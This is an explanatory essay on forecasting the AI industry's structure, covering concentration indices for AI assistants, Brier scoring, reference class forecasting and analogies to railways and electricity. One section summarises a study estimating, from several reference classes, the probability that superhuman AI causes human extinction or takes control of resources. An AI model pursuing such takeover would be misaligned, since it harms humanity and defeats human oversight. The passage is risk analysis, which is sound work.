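# Forecasting the structure of the AI industry when historical comparisons stop working

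## What is being forecast, and the ideas needed to follow it

Industry forecasting means estimating how many firms will supply a market, how large each will be and how easily others will be able to enter. Economists call this the market's structure. For artificial intelligence, forecasters try to predict three things. The first is market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The second is the conduct of AI labs, the companies or divisions that develop general-purpose AI models. Conduct is the least precisely defined of the three, and covers prices, decisions about whether to release a model, advertising, and which customers a lab turns away. The third is government action, which ranges from merger control to laws on AI.

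In practice the forecast targets affect one another. Early in 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made an agreement with the US defence department, while its rival Anthropic declined a partnership with the department. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), an analysis for the data firm Sensor Tower, found that American uninstalls of ChatGPT then peaked at roughly 200% above the app's average, and that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT led again on every later day that Huang covered, though by a smaller margin than before. A forecast based only on the quality of the two products would have missed these changes.

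Investors can use such forecasts to judge what AI companies are worth. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion at its stock-market listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Either price seems hard to defend without some opinion on how many strong rivals the company will have in ten years. Governments worry more about when to intervene. According to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, acting early may hamper innovation, but if governments wait, a few companies may become too entrenched to dislodge. Companies that build products on another company's model mostly want to know whether they will be able to switch suppliers when the price goes up.

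The AI industry is a stack of markets. The bottom layer is specialised chips, where Nvidia held 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023. The next is cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out computing power; the three largest had 74% of that market in the same year. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use this computing power and large collections of data (which the OECD treats as a separate layer) to train AI models. The top layer is applications, such as assistants, coding tools and business software. Competition differs a lot between layers. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, against 9 in January 2024, and found that a developer usually stays among those offering the best quality for a given price for only a few months. Economists would call that layer contestable, meaning that rivals can readily enter or take customers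 from the leader, but they would not have said the same of chips in 2023. Some firms also work in several layers, and can favour their own products or bundle them.

### Basic terms

To forecast whether ChatGPT will still be the most used AI assistant at the end of 2030, a forecaster might begin by collecting similar earlier cases, such as consumer internet services that led their category three years after launch. This collection is called a reference class. Suppose 12 of 20 such services still led five years later (the numbers are invented). The base rate, the share of cases in the class with that outcome, is then 60%. A forecaster who starts from that 60% and only then asks what is special about ChatGPT is taking the outside view. ChatGPT also belongs to many other reference classes, which can have different base rates. Forecasters call this the reference class problem.

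The inside view starts from the causes at work in the particular case. For example, Google owns a search engine and the Android phone system, and can put its assistant, Gemini, in front of their users as fast as it likes. *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, cites this advantage in explaining Gemini's growth. Someone reasoning this way might expect ChatGPT to lose first place regardless of what happened to the twenty older services.

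A structural break is a change in the process that produces the data, so that past relationships no longer hold. ChatGPT's monthly sessions may contain one. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives estimates by the research firm Graphite in which sessions grew rapidly, stayed largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, and then began to rise again. A forecast that extended the earlier growth would have been too high for a year. We can't tell from the session counts whether the process changed in July 2025 or whether growth slowed in the ordinary way because so many people already used the product.

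Forecasters also need a way to mark a forecast once the outcome is known, and the usual one is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 every time, so an average worse than 0.25 over many questions is worse than no opinion at all. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for the event and for its absence, which doubles every figure. It pays to check before comparing scores from two places.)

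Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the average score that a forecaster can expect from stating *p* is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is the luck in the event itself, which no forecaster can reduce. The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If the true chance is 0.8, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.16, and either rounding up to certainty or hedging down to 0.6 raises this to 0.20. A single score is weak evidence of skill. Someone who said 0.8 and scored 0.64 may have been exactly right, since events with a probability of 0.8 fail to happen one time in five. Only an average over many questions separates skill from luck, and each question must have a clear yes or no answer. That rules out questions like "Will AI labs behave responsibly?", whereas "Will OpenAI show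 advertisements in ChatGPT by the end of May 2026?" had a clear answer.

### Measuring concentration

For concentration, economists and competition agencies mostly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%:

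30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 2,600

Four equal firms would give 2,500, so the extra 100 points come from the firms' unequal shares. A monopoly gives 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many small firms comes close to zero. Because shares are squared, one firm with 40% contributes 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each contribute 400 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is a little under four for the example above.

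American agencies call a market moderately concentrated if its index is between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800. A market of five equal firms (2,000) is therefore highly concentrated, while one of six (1,667) is moderately concentrated. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, since (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800, though the companies may try to rebut the presumption. The agencies set these thresholds in 1982, raised them in 2010 and restored them in 2023, so a market could change category even if no firm's share changed.

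The AI assistants make a good worked case. Sensor Tower (2026) released a report on 16 June 2026 with estimates of each assistant's share of users, counting unique users across mobile apps and the web. The shares for the end of May appear in The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026), and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* has the same three: ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Squaring and adding them gives

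46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,152.96 + 767.29 + 106.09 ≈ 3,026

The remaining 15.6% belongs to assistants such as Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI, none of which has as much as 5%. Their exact shares have little effect on the index. Even if the 15.6% were as concentrated as possible, with three firms at just under 5% and a fourth at 0.6%, they would add fewer than 76 points. The HHI is therefore between about 3,026 and 3,102, equivalent to a market of slightly more than three equal firms. This is far above the US threshold for high concentration, and ChatGPT alone accounts for about 70% of it. If the Gemini and Claude businesses merged, the index would rise by 2 × 27.7 × 10.3, or about 571 points.

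The same arithmetic gives very different results lower in the stack. Nvidia's 90% share of graphics processors in 2023 gives that market an HHI of at least 8,100. In cloud computing, three companies hold 74% of the market, which implies an HHI of at least 1,825, the figure if their shares were equal. The HHI describes a market at one point in time and does not measure how quickly customers could leave, which is why the OECD asks whether AI markets will stay contestable as well as whether they are concentrated now.

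### Why the measure and the date matter

An HHI is usually calculated from each firm's share of all revenue in a market (ProMarket, 2024), but the calculation above uses users as a stand-in. Other measures could also stand in for revenue. Similarweb estimates visits to websites, and Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives its October figures. Graphite combines sessions in mobile apps with sessions on the web. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) is based on a survey that asked US adults which chatbots they ever use. Ramp, an expense-management startup, covers business customers by tracking which AI providers its client companies pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported Ramp's April figures.

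| What the percentage counts | Date (2026) | ChatGPT / OpenAI | Gemini / Google | Claude / Anthropic | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique users, app and web | End of May | 46.4 | 27.7 | 10.3 | 3,026–3,102 | The Nation Thailand |
| Website visits | May | about 53 | 27–28 | close to 9 | about 3,700 | Similarweb |
| Website visits, seven chatbots | October | 56.6 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 3,951–4,000 | Momentic |
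| App and web sessions, six chatbots | September | over 81 | under 10 | under 10 | above 6,500 | EconoTimes |
| US adults who ever use it | February | 44 | 24 | 6 | – | Pew Research Center |
| Ramp's business clients that pay for it | April | 32.3 | – | 34.4 | – | Axios |

The survey and Ramp percentages can't be used to calculate an HHI because they aren't shares of a single total. Pew's respondents could name several chatbots, and the figures for the seven on its list add up to 116%. Likewise, a company in the Ramp data can pay both OpenAI and Anthropic.

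The gap between 3,026 and 6,500 is more surprising, since both describe AI assistants within the same few months. Part of the gap comes from whether phone apps are counted. Momentic gave ChatGPT 57.4% of web visits in September, while Graphite, which included apps, gave it over 81% of sessions that month. Both estimates draw on Similarweb data. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* found that counting apps makes total AI use four to five times larger than web-only counts, so a ranking by website visits leaves out most of the activity. Differences in time spent per user also contribute. Huang put ChatGPT at about 215 minutes per user per month, Claude at 120 and Gemini at 100, but someone who opens Gemini once and someone who talks to ChatGPT all day both count as one user. Sensor Tower reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant with less than 5% of users, was among the three that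 together accounted for nearly 90% of time spent in assistant apps in early 2026.

Financial measures differ even more from measures of use, and they can change which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by revenue despite having far fewer users, because relatively few people and companies can spend a lot. About 13% of Claude's users pay for a subscription, the highest rate among the large assistants in the Sensor Tower data that The Nation Thailand cites, and a business that runs Claude inside its own software may never be counted as a visitor to Claude's website. The two companies also count revenue differently. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), notes that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share for some partner channels, so the same sales would look larger in Anthropic's accounts.

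Ramp's figures give the share of companies that pay each provider, whatever the amount, as The Decoder noted. A firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as a firm that spends millions. The Decoder also noted that Ramp's clients are heavily American.

Estimates of market share can also depend on which firm supplies the data. In February, Fortune (2026) reported figures from the data firm Apptopia that put Elon Musk's assistant Grok third in app use, with a 15.2% share. Sensor Tower, another data firm, put Grok below 5% at the end of May. A drop that large is more likely to come from the two firms counting different things, though this market can change a lot in three months.

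Whether a forecast is right also depends on the dates it covers. ChatGPT had about 76% of visits to AI websites in June 2025, which implies an HHI above 5,700. Similarweb's shares implied about 3,700 in May 2026, and the Momentic figures, which cover a slightly different set of websites, implied nearly 4,000 by October. A mid-2025 forecast that concentration in web visits would fall within a year was therefore right, but a May 2026 forecast that it would keep falling was wrong by the autumn.

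"Will one company dominate AI assistants?" can be scored only once it names a measure, a threshold and a date, as in "Will the HHI for AI assistants, on Sensor Tower's worldwide shares of unique users, be above 3,000 at the end of May 2027?" A forecaster who gives this a probability of 0.8 will get a Brier score of 0.04 if the HHI is above 3,000 and 0.64 if it isn't.

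## Choosing a reference class

Some fifty years ago, by his own account, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman ignored a base rate while writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making with a group at the Hebrew University. He asked everyone to write down when they would hand the finished book to the education ministry, and the answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that he couldn't think of one that had finished in under seven years. In an interview reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman recalls that the expert also rated their own group slightly below average. The group carried on anyway. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that they finished eight years later and that schools rarely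 used the book.

The expert had known about the other groups, but his own written guess was still no more than two and a half years.

### The procedure

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) sets out five steps for using such knowledge. Its main example is a publisher guessing how many copies a book will sell.

1. Choose a class of past cases whose outcomes the forecaster knows or can estimate, such as books on the same topic.
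2. Find the average outcome in the class and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new case from its own particulars.
4. Estimate how well such intuitions predict outcomes, as a correlation *ρ* between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect).
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

estimate = class average + *ρ* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose the publisher expects 12,000 copies, books of this type average 4,000, and he thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. A rough value for *ρ* is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If *ρ* were zero, he should forecast 4,000 for every book, however much he liked it.

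The same calculation works for market share. In an invented example, early leaders held 30% of their markets on average six years later, and an analyst with a *ρ* of 0.3 expects ChatGPT to hold 50%. The corrected forecast is 36%. Knowing the details of a case also narrows the range of plausible outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − *ρ*²) times the range for the class, so a *ρ* of 0.4 makes it only 8% narrower.

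Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had systematically tested the procedure. Planners later adopted a version that Flyvbjerg calls reference class forecasting. It has three steps: pick the class, obtain its distribution of outcomes, and place the new case in that distribution. Planners use intuition only at the last step, and only if there is evidence that the new case is better or worse than the rest.

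### Why it corrects planners

People who forecast a project from its plan imagine it going roughly as intended. But a building opens on time only if no supplier is late, nobody strikes and the weather is good. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Planners therefore underestimate how long projects take, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. The completion times of past projects already include such delays, so a forecaster who uses them doesn't have to foresee which mishap will occur.

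Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found that rail projects overran their cost forecasts by 44.7% on average after inflation, bridges and tunnels by 33.8% and roads by 20.4%, with no improvement over 70 years. If poor data and poor models were the cause, the errors would have gone in both directions and shrunk as the models got better. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate underestimation by promoters who want their project to win the money.

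The UK government required planners to add to their budgets according to Flyvbjerg's figures. Based on 172 completed road projects, they had to add 15% if they accepted a 50% risk of overrun, and 32% if they accepted only a 20% risk. For rail the additions were 40% and 57%. The first recorded use was in October 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million. The reviewers, the engineering firm Ove Arup, applied the rail figures and got £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the tram project's eventual overrun at 52% in real terms. That is just within the 57% addition, but the comparison is loose because Arup had examined one line at an early stage.

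Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5% on 39 large British transport projects approved after reference class forecasting became compulsory, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury study. This comparison is weakened by differences in the data, since the earlier study covered 50 public projects of many kinds and Park's data left out projects that sponsors had cancelled. A US comparison group provides further evidence that the method helped. Only 53% of 68 US projects finished within budgets meant to be sufficient 70% of the time, while 62% of the British projects finished within budgets meant to be sufficient half the time. The method removed most of the average error, but the cost of any one project remained very uncertain, with British results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost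 Estimation* (Themsen, 2019) followed a Danish project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives even with reference class forecasting.

This evidence applies only partly to industry forecasts. A lab's projection of its own revenue looks a lot like a promoter's budget, and the same correction should help. An outside analyst predicting who will lead a market has less reason to be optimistic, and may be wrong in another direction. Analysts also have far fewer cases. Alexander Budzier's database contains more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries, according to the Project Management Institute (PMI, 2026), while someone forecasting market leadership is unlikely to find even sixty comparable markets.

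### The reference class problem

The procedure starts with choosing a class, a step that has troubled philosophers since the nineteenth century. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines the reference class problem as arising when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other. The counts alone then can't determine which rate applies to the case.

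Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But several classes may meet that standard, and narrowing further leaves too little data. In Roth and Tolbert's example, a life insurer that looks for past customers identical to Alice in every way will find none, and each way of relaxing the match gives a different death rate. Some philosophers thought this problem refuted the idea that a probability is a frequency but didn't affect other accounts of probability. Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it also arise if probability is a logical relation, a physical tendency or a personal degree of belief.

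If two of an insurer's models are equally well supported but disagree about a large group of customers, the insurer can check what happened to that group and correct at least one of the models. An analyst forecasting the structure of the AI industry can't do this, because there is only one AI industry.

A forecaster who uses a reference class needs to assume that its cases are what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would leave her probabilities unchanged. For example, "A lasted and B failed" must be exactly as likely as "B lasted and A failed". The cases may differ in many ways and needn't be independent of one another, but she must have no information that separates them on the question she is forecasting. The new case must also be exchangeable with the others. If she learns that leaders last longer when they also own the device their customers use, the cases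 are exchangeable only within two groups, the device owners and the rest. The philosopher Wesley Salmon set a stricter requirement, that no further division of the class would produce groups with different rates. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can confirm this with finite data, since it would mean trying every possible division.

### What a closer class costs

This example uses invented counts to estimate whether an early leader will still lead six years later. Of 60 early leaders in new technology markets, 18 still led after six years. Twelve of the 60 ran consumer online services, and 6 of those still led. Four of the 12 faced larger rivals with their own distribution, as ChatGPT does, and 3 of those still led.

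The raw percentages (30, 50 and 75) overstate what the small classes can tell anyone. A simple correction is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before seeing any cases. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimate and its standard deviation, a measure of how far off it may be, are

*m* = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

standard deviation = √( *m*(1 − *m*) / (*n* + 3) )

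| Class | Still led | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All early leaders | 18 of 60 | 31% | 6 points |
| Consumer online services | 6 of 12 | 50% | 13 points |
| Those facing larger rivals with distribution | 3 of 4 | 67% | 18 points |

The forecast more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, and the wording a client would hear changes from "probably not" to "probably". But if the true rate for consumer services were 50%, four cases would include three or more lasting leaders 31% of the time by luck, so the gap between the two lower rows is weak evidence of a real difference. Twelve cases drawn from a population with a 30% rate would include six or more lasting leaders only about 12% of the time. That is more suggestive, but less so if the analyst tried eight ways of narrowing the class and kept the one that looked interesting.

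The Brier score gives a rough way to weigh a class's relevance against the noise in its estimate. Noise adds the square of the estimate's standard deviation to the expected score, and using a class whose true rate is wrong for the case adds the square of that gap. The noise adds about 0.003 for the broad class of sixty, 0.017 for the twelve services and 0.032 for the four. Even if the twelve have exactly the right rate for ChatGPT, they beat the sixty only when the broad rate is wrong for it by more than about 11 or 12 percentage points. The four beat the twelve only when the rate for the twelve is wrong by more than about 12 percentage points. The counts don't show how large these gaps are, so forecasters have to estimate them from judgements about causes, which they dispute.

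### The outside view dispute

Long-running arguments over which reference class to use are nicknamed "reference class tennis". One person compares AI to electricity, another compares it to the arrival of a new species, and each rejects the other's class until both give up. On this account, the outside view is only an indirect form of intuition, because people choose the class that gives the answer they already hold.

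Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks the term "outside view" does harm. His *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists what he had heard people call the outside view, including counts of similar events, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, gut priors and the feeling that a claim is too weird to be true. One well-known model of AI timelines was on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The good record of the planning research was therefore leading people to put undeserved trust in other methods, so he recommended dropping the term and naming the method.

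A critical reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that the remedy is to ask what they mean. Another reader kept the distinction as one between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder version "very sensible" but stood by the stronger one. The choice of word matters little, but his complaint about borrowed credit seems right. A forecaster who has counted twelve cases can cite Flyvbjerg's work on railways to support the method, but one who merely finds a claim weird should not.

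Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, attacks the word "the". Manheim, a superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record in scored tournaments), asks how likely Kim Jong-un is to stay alive. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators of small nuclear powers who have watched what happened to Gaddafi form a class of one. A demographer and a political scientist will choose differently because they have different models of what kills dictators, so the class always comes from a model. His advice is to consult several, and Kahneman said much the same in the interview: if the classes agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, think more. Readers complained that this left open how to choose between them, and one offered $100 for a solution. Manheim's answer was that causal understanding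 should come first. For share prices he had simply read the forecast off the options market, and beat superforecasters who had built their own models from price histories. (How to weight classes that disagree is a question for the later section on combining forecasts.)

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, argues that reference class tennis stops once someone has a causal model that explains the data. His example is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schools paid for test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching more. Because we know why this happens, we also know when it won't. For example, no shoe factory will falsify its sales to change national GDP and thereby the central bank's interest rate. Where no such model exists, Armstrong would trust a long and dense trend like Moore's law, the steady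 doubling of transistors on a chip. He would distrust a curve through a few chosen points, such as the evolution of the brain, farming and the industrial revolution. A commenter objected that those transitions may share a cause in how innovations spread.

Armstrong's solution doesn't yet work for AI markets, because no one has a causal model that explains market leadership well. Partial knowledge of the causes still helps, because it suggests which features the reference class should share with AI markets.

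### "This time is different"

Many forecasts of drastic change from AI rest on the claim that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, so no base rate applies. Critics answer that people have often made such claims and have usually been wrong. They also object that no evidence could count against the claim, because one can always imagine a system powerful enough to escape any comparison.

The best data on how people overrate the uniqueness of their own case come from project management. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which the managers of 219 IT projects rated, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare. Each extra point was associated with about five more percentage points of cost overrun. The researchers then compared the 59 projects rated 7 or higher with 6,219 others, and in every case someone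 in the same organisation or industry had done something similar. One manager gave a 10 to his company's first Czech installation of warehouse software that it had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places.

A sample of corporate IT projects provides strong evidence about managers but weaker evidence about AI, because it contains few things that nobody has done before. Flyvbjerg conceded in 2006 that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes and that new technologies make a reference class harder to choose. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, found that IT projects were riskier than any of 22 other types, so a software budget based on road projects would have been badly wrong. Claims that "this time is different" have a poor record, but that base rate also comes from a class somebody chose, and predictions that a machine would never fly belong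 to another class with a poor record.

Kahneman and Tversky gave a better reason for caution. A forecaster who is willing to predict exceptional outcomes will get a few right, but will also predict many that never happen.

Arguing that a case differs from past ones is useful when the forecaster specifies which variable differs and in which direction. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear power stations, which no country had yet done on that scale. He proposed using the overruns on roads, bridges and railways as a floor, since nuclear work would surely be riskier. Similarly, someone who thinks ChatGPT's lead is more fragile than past leads because its users can switch in a minute can use the rate at which past leaders kept their leads as a ceiling. Others can check the claim about switching.

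### Many classes at once

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) estimates the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at intellectual work in general. He tries to answer the objection that each side of a debate can pick the reference class that favors its view. He collects several classes, lists reasons for and against each, and reports what each implies about human extinction within fifty years.

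| Class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a more capable species arrived | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that looked threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

Depending on how he combines the classes, the average risk of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than thousandfold difference. His estimates of the share of human resources that such AI would control range from 5 to 60%.

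The inventions row shows how strongly the estimate depends on the prior when the event has never happened. Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the counts. After 20 threatening inventions and no extinction, that gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%. The uniform prior used above would nearly double the estimate, to 1/22, or 4.5%.

The work is rough, as he warns. One row gives a weighted average of 30.5% for values between 34.3% and 69.3%, which is impossible. His defence of the method holds up better than the individual figures. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that anyone can see which class a high or low answer depends on. The high answers here depend on what humans did to other animals, so a reader who thinks that comparison is wrong knows which row to strike out. The range is too wide to settle much,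 though it does count against both "no reason to worry" and "doom is more likely than not".

### When a class has broken down

Before trusting a base rate, a forecaster can run some cheap checks on the class. The counts in this part are invented too.

The easiest fault to spot is too few members. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest a minimum of 20 to 30 past projects, and there are only four close cases. A quick check is to reclassify one doubtful case and see how much the estimate changes. If one of the three lasting leaders only shared first place, and the analyst counts it as a failure, the estimate from the four cases falls from 67% to 50%. The same change in the class of 60 lowers the estimate from 31% to 29%.

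Members of a reference class may also differ on the variable that drives the outcome. If 15 of the 30 leaders whose customers found it hard to switch lasted, but only 3 of the 30 whose customers could switch easily did, the estimates with the uniform prior are 50% and 12.5%. A forecast for an assistant that people can leave in a minute should start from 12.5%, not from the overall figure of 31%. The variable should be chosen in advance for a causal reason, because splitting sixty cases by twenty different variables will almost always show a large gap somewhere.

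An analyst can detect a changed process by sorting the cases by date. If 12 of the 30 older leaders lasted but only 6 of the 30 recent ones did, the estimates are 41% and 22%, and the pooled rate is probably out of date. With samples this small, the difference could be chance; a later section covers formal tests for a structural break. A process can also change after the newest case in the class, for instance through a new law on default settings, and sorting will not reveal that.

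Reference classes made up only of survivors are the hardest to detect, because the missing cases aren't in the data. Kahneman's expert could truthfully have said that the groups that finished took seven to ten years, and the forecast would have left out the 40% that never finished. Lists of early market leaders compiled from memory have the same weakness, since people remember the firms that lasted. If the 60 leaders came from such a list, and it omitted another 20 that led for a year or two and disappeared, including them would lower the estimate from 31% to 23%. To avoid this, the analyst should compile the list from sources published while each firm was leading, such as trade directories or market reports, and only then look up what happened to the firms.

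## Past industries as analogies for AI

Most people who compare AI with railways or electricity have one industry in mind and expect whatever shaped it to shape AI too. They are reasoning by analogy, which means carrying over a mechanism from one or a few cases. For example, railway companies ran out of money and stronger ones absorbed them, so they expect the same of AI companies. Using a reference class means counting outcomes across many cases and carrying over a frequency. If 18 of 60 early leaders lasted, a forecaster would start with a chance near 30% that an early AI leader will last.

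An analogy needs far fewer cases than a reference class, which makes it useful when few comparable cases exist, but also easy to misuse. One case can be enough to explain a mechanism, such as why a bankrupt rival is cheap to buy, but it can't show how often the mechanism works, especially if the forecaster picked the case knowing how it ended. To check an analogy, a reader has to know what the cause was, what market structure it produced, and whether anything about AI would prevent the same result. The usual comparisons for market structure are railways, electricity supply, internet platforms and car making. Scenario writers also borrow from oil and generic drugs, and people who study regulation borrow from nuclear power.

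### Railways

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railway-style bust could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In such a bust, investors have paid for more capacity than customers will buy, so revenue disappoints and funding stops. Firms that depended on outside capital then have to sell to whoever still has cash.

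Britain's railways fit the pattern of a single shakeout after which the industry settled. According to *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026), Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of new railway between 1844 and 1847, funded mostly by a speculative bubble that collapsed in 1847. The industry then consolidated into a few large regional monopolies. Parliament responded with rate controls and a duty to let other companies use the track, and the railways fought both for decades. American railways had no such single shakeout. The historian Richard White told the journalist Derek Thompson that most of the country's busts in this period began with a railway depression, and he named the crashes of 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s.

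A similar mechanism operated outside railways. The economic historian Langlois argues that the Great Depression crippled the price system and so favoured large firms, which could move capital internally when markets couldn't.

The AI build-out is large enough for the comparison. West (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. She also cited Morgan Stanley's projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. Lenders and investors would have to supply the rest.

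The railway analogy is weaker in other ways. A railway line gives its owner power over the towns along it, but a data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, so consolidation in AI would not produce regional monopolies. Track also lasts for decades, while AI chips go out of date in years, so whoever buys a bankrupt data centre gets an asset that quickly loses value. Finally, the biggest builders in AI have large profits from other businesses, so the firms at risk are the labs and smaller cloud companies that depend on outside funding. This last difference makes Wheeler's prediction more plausible, unless the big companies borrow so much that they get into financial trouble too.

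*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, identifies another difference between AI and earlier infrastructure booms. The owners of earlier infrastructure mostly failed to capture the gains it made possible, so the gains spread. The large cloud companies may be able to capture the gains from AI, whether the boom pays off or ends in consolidation. The main exception in the paper is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because they would remain usable after a crash.

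Wheeler's analogy also applies only after a bust, so a forecaster still has to estimate how likely a bust is. If she estimates a 30% chance of a bust by 2030 and a 60% chance that a big company then absorbs a leading lab, this route adds only 18 percentage points to her forecast.

### Electricity supply

People who expect AI models to become a cheap commodity tend to compare them to electricity. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Grogan argues that a lab's head start doesn't last, because training data comes mostly from the public internet and technical reports describe the training methods. His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Once rivals give away comparable models, he argues, prices fall towards the cost of running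 them, and the labs still have enormous fixed costs to cover. He compares the labs to early electric utilities, which made much economic activity possible but earned a regulated margin on transmission. He expects the profits to go to companies with proprietary data and systems built into their customers' work. He expects cloud companies to do well too, because customers can switch models in an afternoon, but moving petabytes of data is slow and expensive.

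Forward Future's newsletter essay *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* notes that electric motors supplied under 5% of the power driving American factories in 1899 and almost 80% three decades later, and that the gains went to the factories.

Electricity is an odd analogy to use in arguing that the AI market will stay open. Utilities earned thin margins because regulators set them, and a utility was typically the only supplier in its area. The analogy therefore supports a forecast of low margins but is much weaker evidence about how many firms there will be. If no regulator sets AI prices, it may not support the forecast of low margins either.

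The other weak point is measurement. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) compares inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, with electricity in 1889. Around then the recording wattmeter let suppliers bill by the kilowatt-hour, and pricing per lamp soon died out. Kilowatt-hours are the same whoever generates them, but answers differ between models, and the buyer often can't tell subtly wrong code from correct code even after paying for it. Economists call a product like this a credence good. Nor can anyone observe how hard a request is until a model has answered it. Buyers who can't judge quality tend to pay for a trusted name, and *The Graded Kilobyte* describes most of them as sending every request to the most expensive model. Forecasters have reason to watch for a reliable way of grading answers, because it would make the electricity analogy much stronger.

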